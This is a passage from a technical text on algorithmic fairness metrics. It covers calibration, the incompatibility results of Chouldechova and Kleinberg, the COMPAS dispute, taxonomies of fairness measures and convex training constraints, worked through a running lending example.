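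Like other measures that use only observed data, these cannot show how a classifier reaches its decisions. Hardt and colleagues construct one score that relies partly on a stand-in for the protected trait, such as the language someone speaks at home, and another that relies only on wealth. The two scores have the same joint distribution with group and outcome, so each of these measures has the same value for both.

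### Calibration

Many lenders use a score rather than a yes or no. A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the probability of repayment in each group. For example, 70% of the protected applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, and so do 70% of the comparison applicants with that score. Some authors require only that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. Predictive parity is coarser because it averages over everyone above the cut-off.

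Applying a single cut-off to a calibrated score generally violates equalized odds. de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a bank that approves anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying. In one group, the chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and in the other from 50% to 100%. The approved applicants of both groups are spread evenly between 75% and 100%, so 87.5% of them repay and predictive parity holds. Yet the bank denies 56% of the applicants who would repay in the first group and 42% in the second. It also approves 6% of those who would default in the first group and 25% in the second. The bank holds everyone to the same standard, and the gaps arise only because the groups have different shares of people on each side of the cut-off.

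*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that low prediction error often implies calibration by group under very general conditions. Ordinary training therefore often produces calibration without a constraint, so calibration is weak evidence that a developer has done anything about discrimination.

Calibration is also compatible with redlining. Suppose the two groups live in separate neighbourhoods and the lender scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, giving protected applicants 0.40 and the others 0.60. These scores match the groups' true repayment rates, so the score is calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender denies all 400 protected applicants, including the 160 who would repay.

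### The identity that links the rates

The conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity follows from counting the same people in two ways. Let p be a group's base rate and n its size. The lender approves FPR × (1 − p)n defaulters and TPR × pn repayers. Among the approved, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

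FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this identity in a study of tools that predict reoffending. It holds for the lender:

protected: (0.40/0.60) × (0.20/0.80) × 0.60 = 0.10

comparison: (0.60/0.40) × (0.16/0.84) × 0.70 = 0.20

If both groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates are proportional to p/(1 − p). This factor is 0.67 in the protected group and 1.5 in the comparison group, so the comparison group's false positive rate must be 2.25 times as high. A classifier can therefore satisfy predictive parity together with equal opportunity, but not with equalized odds.

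Suppose the lender satisfies equalized odds by approving protected repayers and defaulters at the comparison group's rates. It then approves 112 of the 160 protected repayers (70%) and 48 of the 240 protected defaulters (20%). Of the 160 protected applicants approved, 70% repay, compared with 84% in the comparison group. Closing both error gaps widens the predictive parity gap from 4 points to 14.

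Perfect prediction is one exception, because no approved applicant defaults and no repayer is denied. There are also degenerate exceptions, such as a lender that approves half of the repayers in each group and nobody else, which would give both groups a TPR of 0.5, an FPR of 0 and a PPV of 1. The first version of Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) excludes such cases by stating the identity only for a PPV strictly between 0 and 1.

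Equalized odds conflicts with demographic parity too. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the selection rates are 0.4 × TPR + 0.6 × FPR and 0.6 × TPR + 0.4 × FPR. These are equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means the lender approves applicants who would default at the same rate as those who would repay.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a cut-off. They consider three conditions on a score:

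- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of repayers, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of repayers and x that of defaulters. Then

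(1 − p)x + py = p

For the lender's two groups, this gives 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4 and 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6. The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both equations. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces this problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The paper also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, the groups will differ on some criterion outside the checklist, even if their base rates are equal. That criterion can be any mathematical function of the applicants' details, so it may not correspond to anything a person would call unfair.

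### What relaxing the requirements allows

In practice, a lender would accept small gaps, and Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem with a tolerance. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or repayers in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 0.75)

With a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105. The lender's base rates differ by 0.20, so its repayers would need an average score of about 0.9, which is close to perfect prediction. With a tolerance of 5%, f is 0.32, and the theorem no longer restricts this lender.

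In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the impossibility results matter less in practice than researchers assume. They varied the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV in steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that keep the gaps between two groups within a tolerance. They found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates, when they allowed no gap, and 199,314 when they allowed gaps of up to 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

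The loan example, which is at that limit, has solutions within 5 points. The lender could approve 75% of repayers and 5% of defaulters in the protected group, and 70% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in the comparison group. The PPV would be 91% in both groups, to the nearest point. But this lender currently approves 60% of protected repayers and 10% of protected defaulters, so it would need a much better model. If the comparison group's rates stay as they are, the protected group can reach a PPV of at most 77% within the tolerance on error rates, while the comparison group's PPV is 84%.

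Bell and colleagues' experiments on five real datasets have a similar limitation. They looked for a set of people whose selection would satisfy all three limits without lowering the PPV. If such a set exists, so does a rule that selects it, but an algorithm that sees only the applicants' details may be unable to find that rule. They found that it helps to have base rates near 50%, an accurate model, and few loans to give, since a lender that approves only its best-scoring applicants has a higher PPV. Dividing people by both race and sex tends to make the problem harder, because the differences in base rates between the smaller groups are at least as large as those between groups divided by race or sex alone.

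Equal accuracy is much easier to combine with equalized odds. A lender that is wrong about 25% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in each group is right about 75% of each group, whatever the base rates. Bell and colleagues calculate that, with a tolerance γ and a base-rate gap d, the share of all possible pairs of error rates compatible with near-equal accuracy is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². This share is three-quarters when the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the gap is 20.

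Another approach requires the score to be calibrated but only the decisions to have equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that both can hold. In the loan example, suppose the lender can approve 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. It gives approved applicants a score of 0.70 if they belong to the protected group and 0.84 if they do not, and gives denied applicants 0.20 and 0.36 respectively. These scores match the repayment rates from the counts above, so they are calibrated. A single cut-off of 0.5 then produces equalized odds. Predictive parity still fails, and the lender has to discard any finer information it had about individual applicants.

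*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated score can satisfy only one error condition, such as equal false negative rates across groups. Any algorithm that achieves both does no better than randomizing a percentage of an existing model's predictions. An applicant with an excellent record could then get a worse score by chance, which is hard to defend as fair.

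The base rates may not be fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who change their behaviour in response to the consequences of a decision. The institution first equalizes the true and false positive rates across groups, partly by randomizing, and then adjusts the stakes, such as fines or benefits, until both groups behave alike. The base rates are then equal, so equalized odds and predictive parity are compatible. But the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. A lender might have to offer protected borrowers better terms than others with the same rating, which looks very much like direct discrimination.

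### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with arrests over the following two years. A positive prediction here is a rating of medium or high risk, which is bad for the defendant, and a false positive is a defendant who received such a rating but did not reoffend.

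| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because it wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly cleared white defendants much more often. ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex and similar age, with similar criminal histories and the same later behaviour. Some critics objected that counting medium scores set the cut-off too low. When ProPublica counted only high scores, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

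Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica's comparison ignored the difference in base rates. *Response to ProPublica*, a summary now on the website of Northpointe's successor, Equivant, rejects the finding of racial bias as an error of method. Northpointe tested for predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly satisfies, meaning that a high score indicates about the same likelihood of reoffending for black and white defendants.

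Both sides had calculated correctly, and Chouldechova's identity explains why they disagreed. If COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for black defendants as for white defendants, its false positive rate would still be 38% for black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants. Lowering the black rate to 23% while keeping the PPV equal would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders, instead of the actual 28%.

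Errors that follow from the arithmetic can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a high-risk rating a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months, black defendants who would not reoffend serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

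Chouldechova suggests that giving up predictive parity may be the best option in some cases, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. A court would then treat two defendants with the same score differently because of race. Predictive parity avoids this but leaves one group with a higher rate of false alarms. The choice depends on whether it matters more for a court to avoid detaining innocent people or to apply a consistent standard. For detention, protecting innocent people seems more important.

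### Biased outcomes

All of these measures assume that the recorded outcome is the right one. ProPublica measured reoffending by new arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have committed new crimes without being caught.

This can make base rates look different when they are equal. Suppose that two groups have 1,000 people each and 400 people in each group reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in the first group and a quarter in the second. The recorded base rates will be 20% and 10%. A score that predicts arrests perfectly will satisfy equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration, yet it will label twice as many people dangerous in the first group as in the second.

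Mistakes in assembling the data can also distort these measures. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing error had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates but substantially changed the predictive values, which the company's defence relied on.

One response is to choose a measure that ignores the recorded outcomes. Fairlearn suggests that demographic parity may be appropriate for this reason when the data are known to contain biases. But demographic parity also ignores real differences in who would repay, so an analyst needs some reason to think that the recorded differences are mostly false or unjust.

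Another approach is to look for evidence from outside the records. In hiring, researchers can run audit studies, in which they send employers matched applications that differ only in a trait such as the applicant's apparent race. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Sariola and colleagues (2026) adjusted hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The result looked fair by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured with audit data. An audit study can reveal discrimination by employers, but it cannot show whether each applicant would have done the job well.

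Hardt and colleagues advise choosing a reliable outcome and treating a violation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness. A classifier can also pass the test and still be unfair.

### Missing outcomes

A real lender sees repayment only for the people it approves. The lender in this example could calculate that 80% of approved protected applicants and 84% of other approved applicants repaid, but not the base rates, the accuracy or either part of equalized odds, which all depend on whether the denied applicants would have repaid. Its approval rate among protected applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 26%, if all 280 denied protected applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. Predictive parity is therefore the only measure in the table that the lender can check, and by that measure the protected group seems, if anything, to have been treated more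 leniently.

Credit bureaus can fill part of the gap, because they also see people's accounts with other lenders. Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 credit scores and counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. With the same cut-off for everyone, black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who did not. However, at the commonly used cut-off score of 620, the probability of default is 18% on any account but only about 2% on the loan in question. A classifier with equal error rates across groups for one kind of default may have unequal rates for the other.

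The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants whom the model would deny and see who repays. If the lender did this for a tenth of its denied protected applicants, it would make 28 extra loans, of which about 6 would be repaid. From these it would estimate that 64 of the 280 denied applicants were creditworthy, with a standard error of about 22. It would then estimate the approval rate among protected repayers at 60%, with a one-standard-error range of 53% to 70%. To detect the 10-point gap with the comparison group, it would have to make many more loans that it expects to lose money on.

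## How the surveys sort the metrics

The measures defined so far give conflicting results for the lender in the running example. Its equal opportunity gap suggests bias against the protected group, while its predictive parity gap suggests, if anything, leniency. Surveys differ on which measures capture discrimination, and of what kind. Some sort the metrics by the cause of the gap and others by the variables in the formula, and the resulting classes only partly match.

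### Sorting by data and by what a measure quantifies

Romei and Ruggieri sort studies rather than formulas. Observational studies use existing records of decisions, such as a bank's loan file. In experimental and quasi-experimental studies, such as audit studies of hiring, researchers control some of the factors that could affect a decision. Romei and Ruggieri put data-mining work, such as searching credit records for discriminatory rules, in a separate class. For their measures, they draw on law and epidemiology, which already used risk differences and odds ratios.

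Readers can use this scheme to judge how far to trust a finding. If two applications differ only in the applicant's apparent race, a consistent difference in replies must come from race, whereas a 20-point gap in loan data has many possible explanations. The scheme does not help an engineer choose a formula, because either kind of study can produce a risk difference.

Žliobaitė, whose 2015 survey also has a journal version from 2017, sorts the measures themselves into four classes. Each class answers a different question about the lender:

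- Statistical tests show whether a gap is likely to be chance. The lender's gap is 6.5 standard errors from zero, so it probably isn't.
- Absolute measures, such as risk difference and impact ratio, give the size of the gap. Here the risk difference is 20 points.
- Conditional measures give the size of the gap that legitimate characteristics leave unexplained. Here it is 2.3 points after allowing for income.
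- Structural measures give the share of people affected. Situation testing flags 14% of the protected group's denials at a threshold of 5 points.

Žliobaitė presents the classes as complementary and lists them roughly in the order in which researchers began to use them. Tests, absolute measures and conditional measures all target indirect discrimination. Structural measures mainly target direct discrimination, although the survey's summary table lists them under both. The emphasis on indirect discrimination makes sense because the models Žliobaitė has in mind never receive the protected trait as an input. Such a model passes the twin test automatically, so any unjustified gap in its decisions must come from indirect discrimination.

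Equal opportunity and predictive parity do not appear in the survey. The nearest thing to them is balanced residuals, which compares how far the decisions fall short of the true outcomes in each group:

d = mean(Y − Ŷ | S = 1) − mean(Y − Ŷ | S = 0)

In the loan example, 40% of protected applicants would repay and 30% get a loan, a shortfall of 10 points. In the comparison group, 60% would repay and 50% get a loan, also a shortfall of 10 points. The shortfalls are equal, so the measure is 0, even though creditworthy protected applicants are less likely to be approved than those in the comparison group. Žliobaitė advises caution with the measure for a different reason. A model that perfectly reproduces discriminatory records has no residuals, so it looks fair.

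### Sorting by cause

In *Anti-discrimination learning*, Zhang and Wu (2017) object that most of these measures capture associations, while discrimination is causal. They classify discrimination by whether it is direct or indirect, and by whether it affects a whole system (such as all applicants to a university), a subgroup (such as applicants for one course) or an individual. Their "group level" therefore refers to a set of similar applicants, whereas "group fairness" in most other surveys means comparing the protected group with everyone else.

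In their loan example, race can affect the decision directly, through ZIP code, or through income. They count the direct effect as direct discrimination and the effect through ZIP code as indirect discrimination, and they accept the effect through income as justified. Risk difference combines all three effects. It measures direct discrimination correctly only if race affects the decision in no other way, and indirect discrimination only if race affects the decision solely through unjustified variables such as ZIP code. Both cases also require the usual causal assumptions, including that nothing else in the data influences the protected trait.

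Comparing similar applicants helps only if the analyst picks the right variables. Zhang and Wu invent a university where men and women with the same test score who apply for the same course have equal chances of admission. An analyst who compares applicants by score alone finds something else:

| Test score | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 35% |
| High | 55% | 65% |

The 10-point gaps arise because more women apply for the course that is harder to get into. Zhang and Wu require the strata to block every route from group to decision except the direct one. They prove that it is enough to check the strata formed by all the direct causes of the decision other than the protected trait. Within those strata, risk difference measures direct discrimination.

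Zhang and Wu therefore disagree with Žliobaitė, who would class the lender's 5-point gap among high-income applicants as indirect discrimination because it comes from a conditional measure. If income is the only other cause of the decision, Zhang and Wu would class the gap as direct, because the lender is treating people with equal incomes differently. Zhang and Wu's label is the better one for a human loan officer who can see applicants' race.

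The causal scheme requires more knowledge than the others. Suppose race affects education, and education affects the loan decision both directly and through neighbourhood. If the analyst accepts the direct effect of education but not the effect through neighbourhood, the data cannot show how much of the gap comes from the unacceptable route, even with a correct causal diagram. *A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* lists this problem among the field's main open challenges. Zhang and Wu avoid it by cutting some of the routes before removing discrimination from the data, but this leaves the unacceptable effect unmeasured.

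### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most later surveys sort group metrics by which variables must be statistically independent. Writing ⊥ for "is independent of", the three criteria are:

- Independence, Ŷ ⊥ S: the decision does not depend on the group. For yes-or-no decisions this is demographic parity.
- Separation, Ŷ ⊥ S | Y: among people with the same true outcome, the decision does not depend on the group. This is equalized odds.
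- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ S | Ŷ: among people who got the same decision, the true outcome does not depend on the group.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* uses this classification, as does *Fairmetrics* (2025), which describes a software package for measuring group fairness. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) goes further and calls most group metrics equivalent to one of the three.

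Equal opportunity is only half of separation, and predictive parity is only half of sufficiency, so "equivalent" is too strong for either pair. Sufficiency also requires that denied applicants in both groups would have repaid at the same rate. For the lender, those rates are 23% in the protected group and 36% in the comparison group, so it misses sufficiency by 13 points, although it comes within 4 points of predictive parity.

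The difference affects which criteria a lender can combine. Let s be a group's selection rate, PPV the repayment rate among those approved, and r the rate at which those denied would have repaid. The group's base rate is then

base rate = s × PPV + (1 − s) × r

If the selection rate (s), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the share of positives among those rejected (r) are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. A lender therefore cannot satisfy both independence and sufficiency if 40% of the protected group and 60% of the comparison group would repay. It can still satisfy independence and predictive parity, for example by approving 40% of each group, with 80% of those approved in each group repaying. Among those denied, 13% of the protected group and 47% of the comparison group would then have repaid. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi,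 2020) gives a similar example and shows that replacing separation with equal opportunity also removes the conflict with independence.

In *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) also distinguish group metrics from individual ones, and metrics that use only observed data from those that rely on a causal model. They stress that, among observational group metrics, independence doesn't require true outcomes, while separation and sufficiency do and so inherit any bias in the recorded outcomes.

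They also argue that group and individual metrics differ in degree. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates between groups across all applicants. A conditional version requires them among people with equal incomes, and the twin test requires them among people who match on every characteristic except the protected trait. On this view, people who disagree about group and individual fairness are really disagreeing about which characteristics a decision-maker may use.

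### Six measures in four schemes

The table leaves out Romei and Ruggieri because they classify types of study rather than metrics. Entries in parentheses are inferred from a scheme's definitions because its paper does not classify that measure.

| Measure | Žliobaitė | Zhang and Wu | Makhlouf and colleagues | Castelnovo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | Absolute, indirect | Association; direct or indirect only in special cases | Independence | Group, no outcome needed |
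| Impact ratio | Absolute, indirect | Association | Independence, relaxed | Group, no outcome needed |
| Unexplained difference | Conditional, indirect | Association; (subgroup-level direct with the right strata) | (Conditional independence) | (Between group and individual) |
| Equal opportunity | (Conditional, with Y as the explanation) | (Association) | Separation, relaxed | Group, outcome needed |
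| Predictive parity | (No matching class) | (Association) | Sufficiency, relaxed | Group, outcome needed |
| Situation testing | Structural, mainly direct | Individual-level direct | (Individual) | (Individual) |

The names of the metrics also differ between these papers. Zhang and Wu's "risk ratio" is the impact ratio, because it divides selection rates, and their "relative chance" is the risk ratio, because it divides denial rates.

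The entries for risk difference differ partly because they describe different things. Žliobaitė's label describes the legal problem a gap may indicate, while "independence" describes the formula. Zhang and Wu ask whether the risk difference equals the effect of discrimination, which it usually does not. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) likewise treats the observational criteria as associations and defines direct and indirect discrimination as causal effects along different paths.

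The disagreement over situation testing is more serious. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) agrees with Zhang and Wu that it measures direct discrimination against an individual, and gives 5% as the typical threshold. Alvarez and Ruggieri use it for indirect discrimination under EU law. They point out that a decision-maker can be liable for indirect discrimination without having planned it, and that many models may not use the protected trait.

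Who is right depends on which people are compared. Zhang and Wu match people on the direct causes of the decision, such as income and neighbourhood, so any remaining difference is direct discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri adjust those characteristics for the effects of the protected trait before matching, so a difference can also come from a neutral rule applied to unequal circumstances.

### Does each metric target one kind of discrimination?

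*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) relates individual fairness to disparate treatment and group fairness to disparate impact. Three hypothetical lenders show why this common shortcut fails. Each approves 50% of its 600 comparison applicants and 30% of its 400 protected applicants. All applicants with good credit records would repay, and none with bad records would.

The biased lender's officers approve all 300 comparison applicants with good records, but only 120 of the 200 protected applicants with good records. They approve nobody else.

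The neighbourhood lender ignores group and credit record. It approves 60% of applicants from the north of town and 20% from the south. Three-quarters of the comparison group live in the north, and three-quarters of the protected group live in the south. Half the applicants in each group and each part of town would repay.

The accurate lender approves everyone with a good record and nobody else. In this lender's town, 50% of the comparison group and 30% of the protected group have good records.

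| Measure | Biased lender | Neighbourhood lender | Accurate lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unexplained difference, given credit record | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 40 points | 20 points | 0 |
| Predictive parity gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protected denials flagged by situation testing | 29% | 0% | 0% |

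Risk difference and impact ratio each have the same value whether the gap comes from direct bias, a proxy or unequal base rates. Unexplained difference and equal opportunity show no discrimination by the accurate lender, but neither shows whether the other two lenders discriminate directly or indirectly. Predictive parity misses both kinds of discrimination. The biased lender passes because everyone it approves repays, and the neighbourhood lender passes because it chooses borrowers equally badly in both groups.

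Situation testing flags only the biased lender when it matches applicants on credit record and part of town. With Alvarez and Ruggieri's comparators, it could also flag the neighbourhood lender. If group membership affects where people live, a protected applicant from the south might be compared with someone in the north, where the approval rate is three times as high. The unexplained difference also depends on the analyst's judgement, and would fall to 0 for the neighbourhood lender if the analyst accepted part of town as a legitimate explanation.

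The law also mixes the two kinds of evidence. *Castaneda v. Partida* was about intentional discrimination, but the main evidence was one group's underrepresentation among jurors. The surveys disagree on what counts as disparate treatment. Makhlouf and colleagues include the indirect use of a protected trait through a proxy, which could cover the neighbourhood lender. Castelnovo and colleagues apply the term only when people who match on everything except the protected trait get different treatment, which would exclude the lender.

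Among motives for discrimination, Romei and Ruggieri distinguish prejudice from "statistical thinking", in which a decision-maker who knows little about an individual relies on the average for that person's group. Statistical thinking produces direct discrimination when base rates differ between groups, so a difference in base rates does not rule out discrimination by a lender. An analyst has to find out how the lender made its decisions. Castelnovo and colleagues describe a useful check for analysts with access to the model, which is to switch each applicant's recorded group, run the model again and count the decisions that change. The count would be zero for the neighbourhood lender, so the analyst still has to look for proxies.

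### What the surveys recommend

Žliobaitė mainly recommends dividing people into segments with similar qualifications and applying normalized difference within each segment. The evidence supports only part of this, because the experiment on artificial data compared absolute measures with one another and did not test conditional measures, structural measures or ways of forming segments. The case for segmenting rests on argument, though the Berkeley admissions figures make that argument strong.

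Zhang and Wu recommend measuring effects along specific causal paths. They support this with proofs and small examples that show what the formulas measure if the causal diagram is correct. They also suggest a tolerance of 0.05 and attribute it to the 1975 British Act, which contains no such number.

Castelnovo and colleagues consider demographic parity reasonable when the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy, when hidden historical bias affects the whole dataset, or when the aim is to enforce equality regardless of the data. They warn that it can backfire if an employer satisfies it by hiring less-skilled members of one group, whose poor results then reinforce the prejudice against them. Separation suits cases with an objective outcome and reflects the point of view of the people being judged, while sufficiency reflects that of the decision-maker, who can see how approved applicants turn out.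 These recommendations rest mainly on reasoning from lending and hiring examples.

The most detailed advice comes from Makhlouf and colleagues, who list 13 features of an application and arrange the main ones in a decision diagram. In simplified form, its questions are:

1. Is the claim one of disparate treatment? If so, use a causal measure.
2. Is discrimination against a combination of traits, or deliberate concealment, likely? If so, use an individual measure.
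3. Does a law or policy set a standard for selection rates? If so, use demographic parity.
4. Are the recorded outcomes unreliable? If so, use demographic parity.
5. Otherwise, choose an error-based measure according to which mistakes matter most and whether the cut-off score is fixed.

The diagram is a helpful checklist, but it leads to two different metrics for loans. Makhlouf and colleagues first argue that fairness in lending depends more on reaching deserving applicants than on avoiding defaults, which favours equal opportunity. Later they recommend predictive parity, because nobody observes whether denied applicants would have repaid. Equal opportunity is the better fairness metric here. The only advantage of predictive parity is that it is easier to measure, and a lender that approves some applicants at random can estimate equal opportunity too.

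The advice on concealment is also doubtful. Makhlouf and colleagues prefer individual measures when discrimination may be concealed, because a dishonest decision-maker can meet a group target by picking members of the protected group at random. But Romei and Ruggieri describe "reverse tokenism", in which a bank rejects a few qualified majority applicants so it can cite them when minority applicants complain. If situation testing uses 10 comparison neighbours, one such rejection lowers the neighbours' approval rate by 10 percentage points, which may be enough to hide the discrimination.

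Makhlouf and colleagues support the diagram with legal sources and invented hiring data, not tests on real decisions, and they warn against following it too rigidly. Some of their claims are wrong. They state that equalized odds guarantees equal accuracy. A lender that approves 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group satisfies equalized odds, but if 40% of protected applicants and 60% of the others repay, its decisions are correct for 76% of protected applicants and 74% of the others. They also say the EEOC's guidelines make a 20% difference in acceptance probability illegal, but the guidelines' four-fifths rule uses the ratio of acceptance rates, not the difference, and is only a rule of thumb.

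Recent work has not produced an agreed replacement. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that group metrics dominate research on software fairness, that researchers apply individual metrics inconsistently, and that only two studies used counterfactual fairness. This shows which metrics researchers find convenient, and those may not be the ones a given application needs.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes a way to sort metrics by principles of justice. All the measures in the table above treat equality as the goal. If a lender approves 30% of protected applicants and 50% of the comparison group, it could reach a risk difference of 0 by cutting the comparison group's rate to 30%, without approving any more protected applicants. Under the max-min principle, a system is better only if the worst-off group does better, so the cut would achieve nothing. Under prioritarianism,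 everyone's welfare counts but the disadvantaged get extra weight, so the cut would be a loss.

Most of these schemes also assume two groups and a yes-or-no decision. *Fairmetrics* keeps to that case partly because researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate more than two groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso et al., 2026) provides software that calculates metrics on the full set of outcomes and again after merging them into two, to show how much the merging distorts the result. For example, suppose a lender approves 42% of each group but gives the comparison group only cheap loans and the protected group only expensive ones. The risk difference is 0 when both types of loan are merged into one outcome, but 42 percentage points for cheap loans alone.

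## Turning a metric into a training constraint

An engineer who has chosen risk difference as the metric can write the training problem in one line:

minimize L(f) subject to |RD(f)| ≤ τ

Here f is the classifier, and the loss L(f) is the share of past applicants whose outcome f predicts wrongly. The absolute value combines the condition RD(f) ≤ τ, which limits the protected group's disadvantage, with −RD(f) ≤ τ, which limits overcorrection at the comparison group's expense. Papers often set τ to 0.05, the figure that some of them wrongly attribute to British law.

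### Why counting decisions is a problem

Most classifiers give each applicant a score h(x) and approve those who score above 0. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the applicant's details, and training means finding good weights. The algorithm checks which small changes to the weights help, then moves the weights in that direction.

Risk difference gives the algorithm almost no guidance of this kind. A small change in the weights usually moves no applicant's score across 0, so the lender's gap stays at 20 points. When one protected applicant's score does cross, the gap falls all at once by 1/400, or 0.25 points. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, identify these flat stretches and the lack of convexity as separate obstacles.

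A constraint is convex if any blend of two permitted solutions is also permitted. This matters because when the loss and the constraints are all convex, an algorithm that can find no better solution nearby has found the best one anywhere. Risk difference fails the test even for a lender that looks only at income:

| Scoring rule | High income | Low income | Who gets a loan | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
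| A | 3 | 1 | Everyone | 0 |
| B | −1 | −3 | Nobody | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | −1 | High incomes only | 0.417 |

Rules A and B both satisfy any tolerance, but the rule halfway between them has a gap of 41.7 percentage points, because two-thirds of the comparison group but only a quarter of the protected group have high incomes.

The loss has the same two defects, since it also counts yes-or-no decisions. Ordinary training, such as logistic regression, avoids them by replacing the loss with a surrogate, a smooth or convex function that increases the further a score lies on the wrong side of 0. The obvious next step is to find a surrogate for the constraint too.

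### The covariance proxy

Zafar and colleagues replace each decision in the constraint with the score behind it. They limit the covariance between group membership and score:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) h(xᵢ) ≤ c

N is the number of applicants, zᵢ is 1 if applicant i is in the protected group and 0 otherwise, and z̄ is the average of z, here 0.4. For two groups the sum simplifies to z̄(1 − z̄)(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of the protected and comparison groups. For the lender, the sum is 0.24 times the difference in average scores, so the constraint requires the two averages to be close. The constraint is convex because an average of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

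The proxy works well when the scores have a well-behaved distribution. In one test, Zafar and colleagues generated 4,000 synthetic people with features drawn from normal distributions. An unconstrained logistic regression approved 33% of one group and 74% of the other. With a tight limit on the covariance, the rates were 50% and 51%.

They also reverse the problem, minimizing the covariance while keeping the loss at most (1 + γ) times its unconstrained minimum. This version matches the third step of a Title VII case, where the question is whether an equally effective practice would have less disparate impact. They suggest setting γ = 0 to get the most fairness possible without reducing accuracy. But logistic regression usually has only one set of weights that minimizes the loss, so γ = 0 returns the original classifier, and an engineer would need to allow some increase in loss to make it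 fairer.

For error rates, the proxy uses only the scores of misclassified people. The constraint is then a difference between two convex functions, and solvers for such problems use heuristics that may stop at a local optimum.

### What the proxy misses

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that zero covariance does not guarantee equal selection rates. They do say that equal selection rates imply a covariance near zero in a large sample. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification*, show with two drawings that neither implication holds. The following scores, for four applicants in each group, give the same readings as their drawings:

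| Classifier | Comparison scores | Protected scores | True gap | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.25 | 0 |
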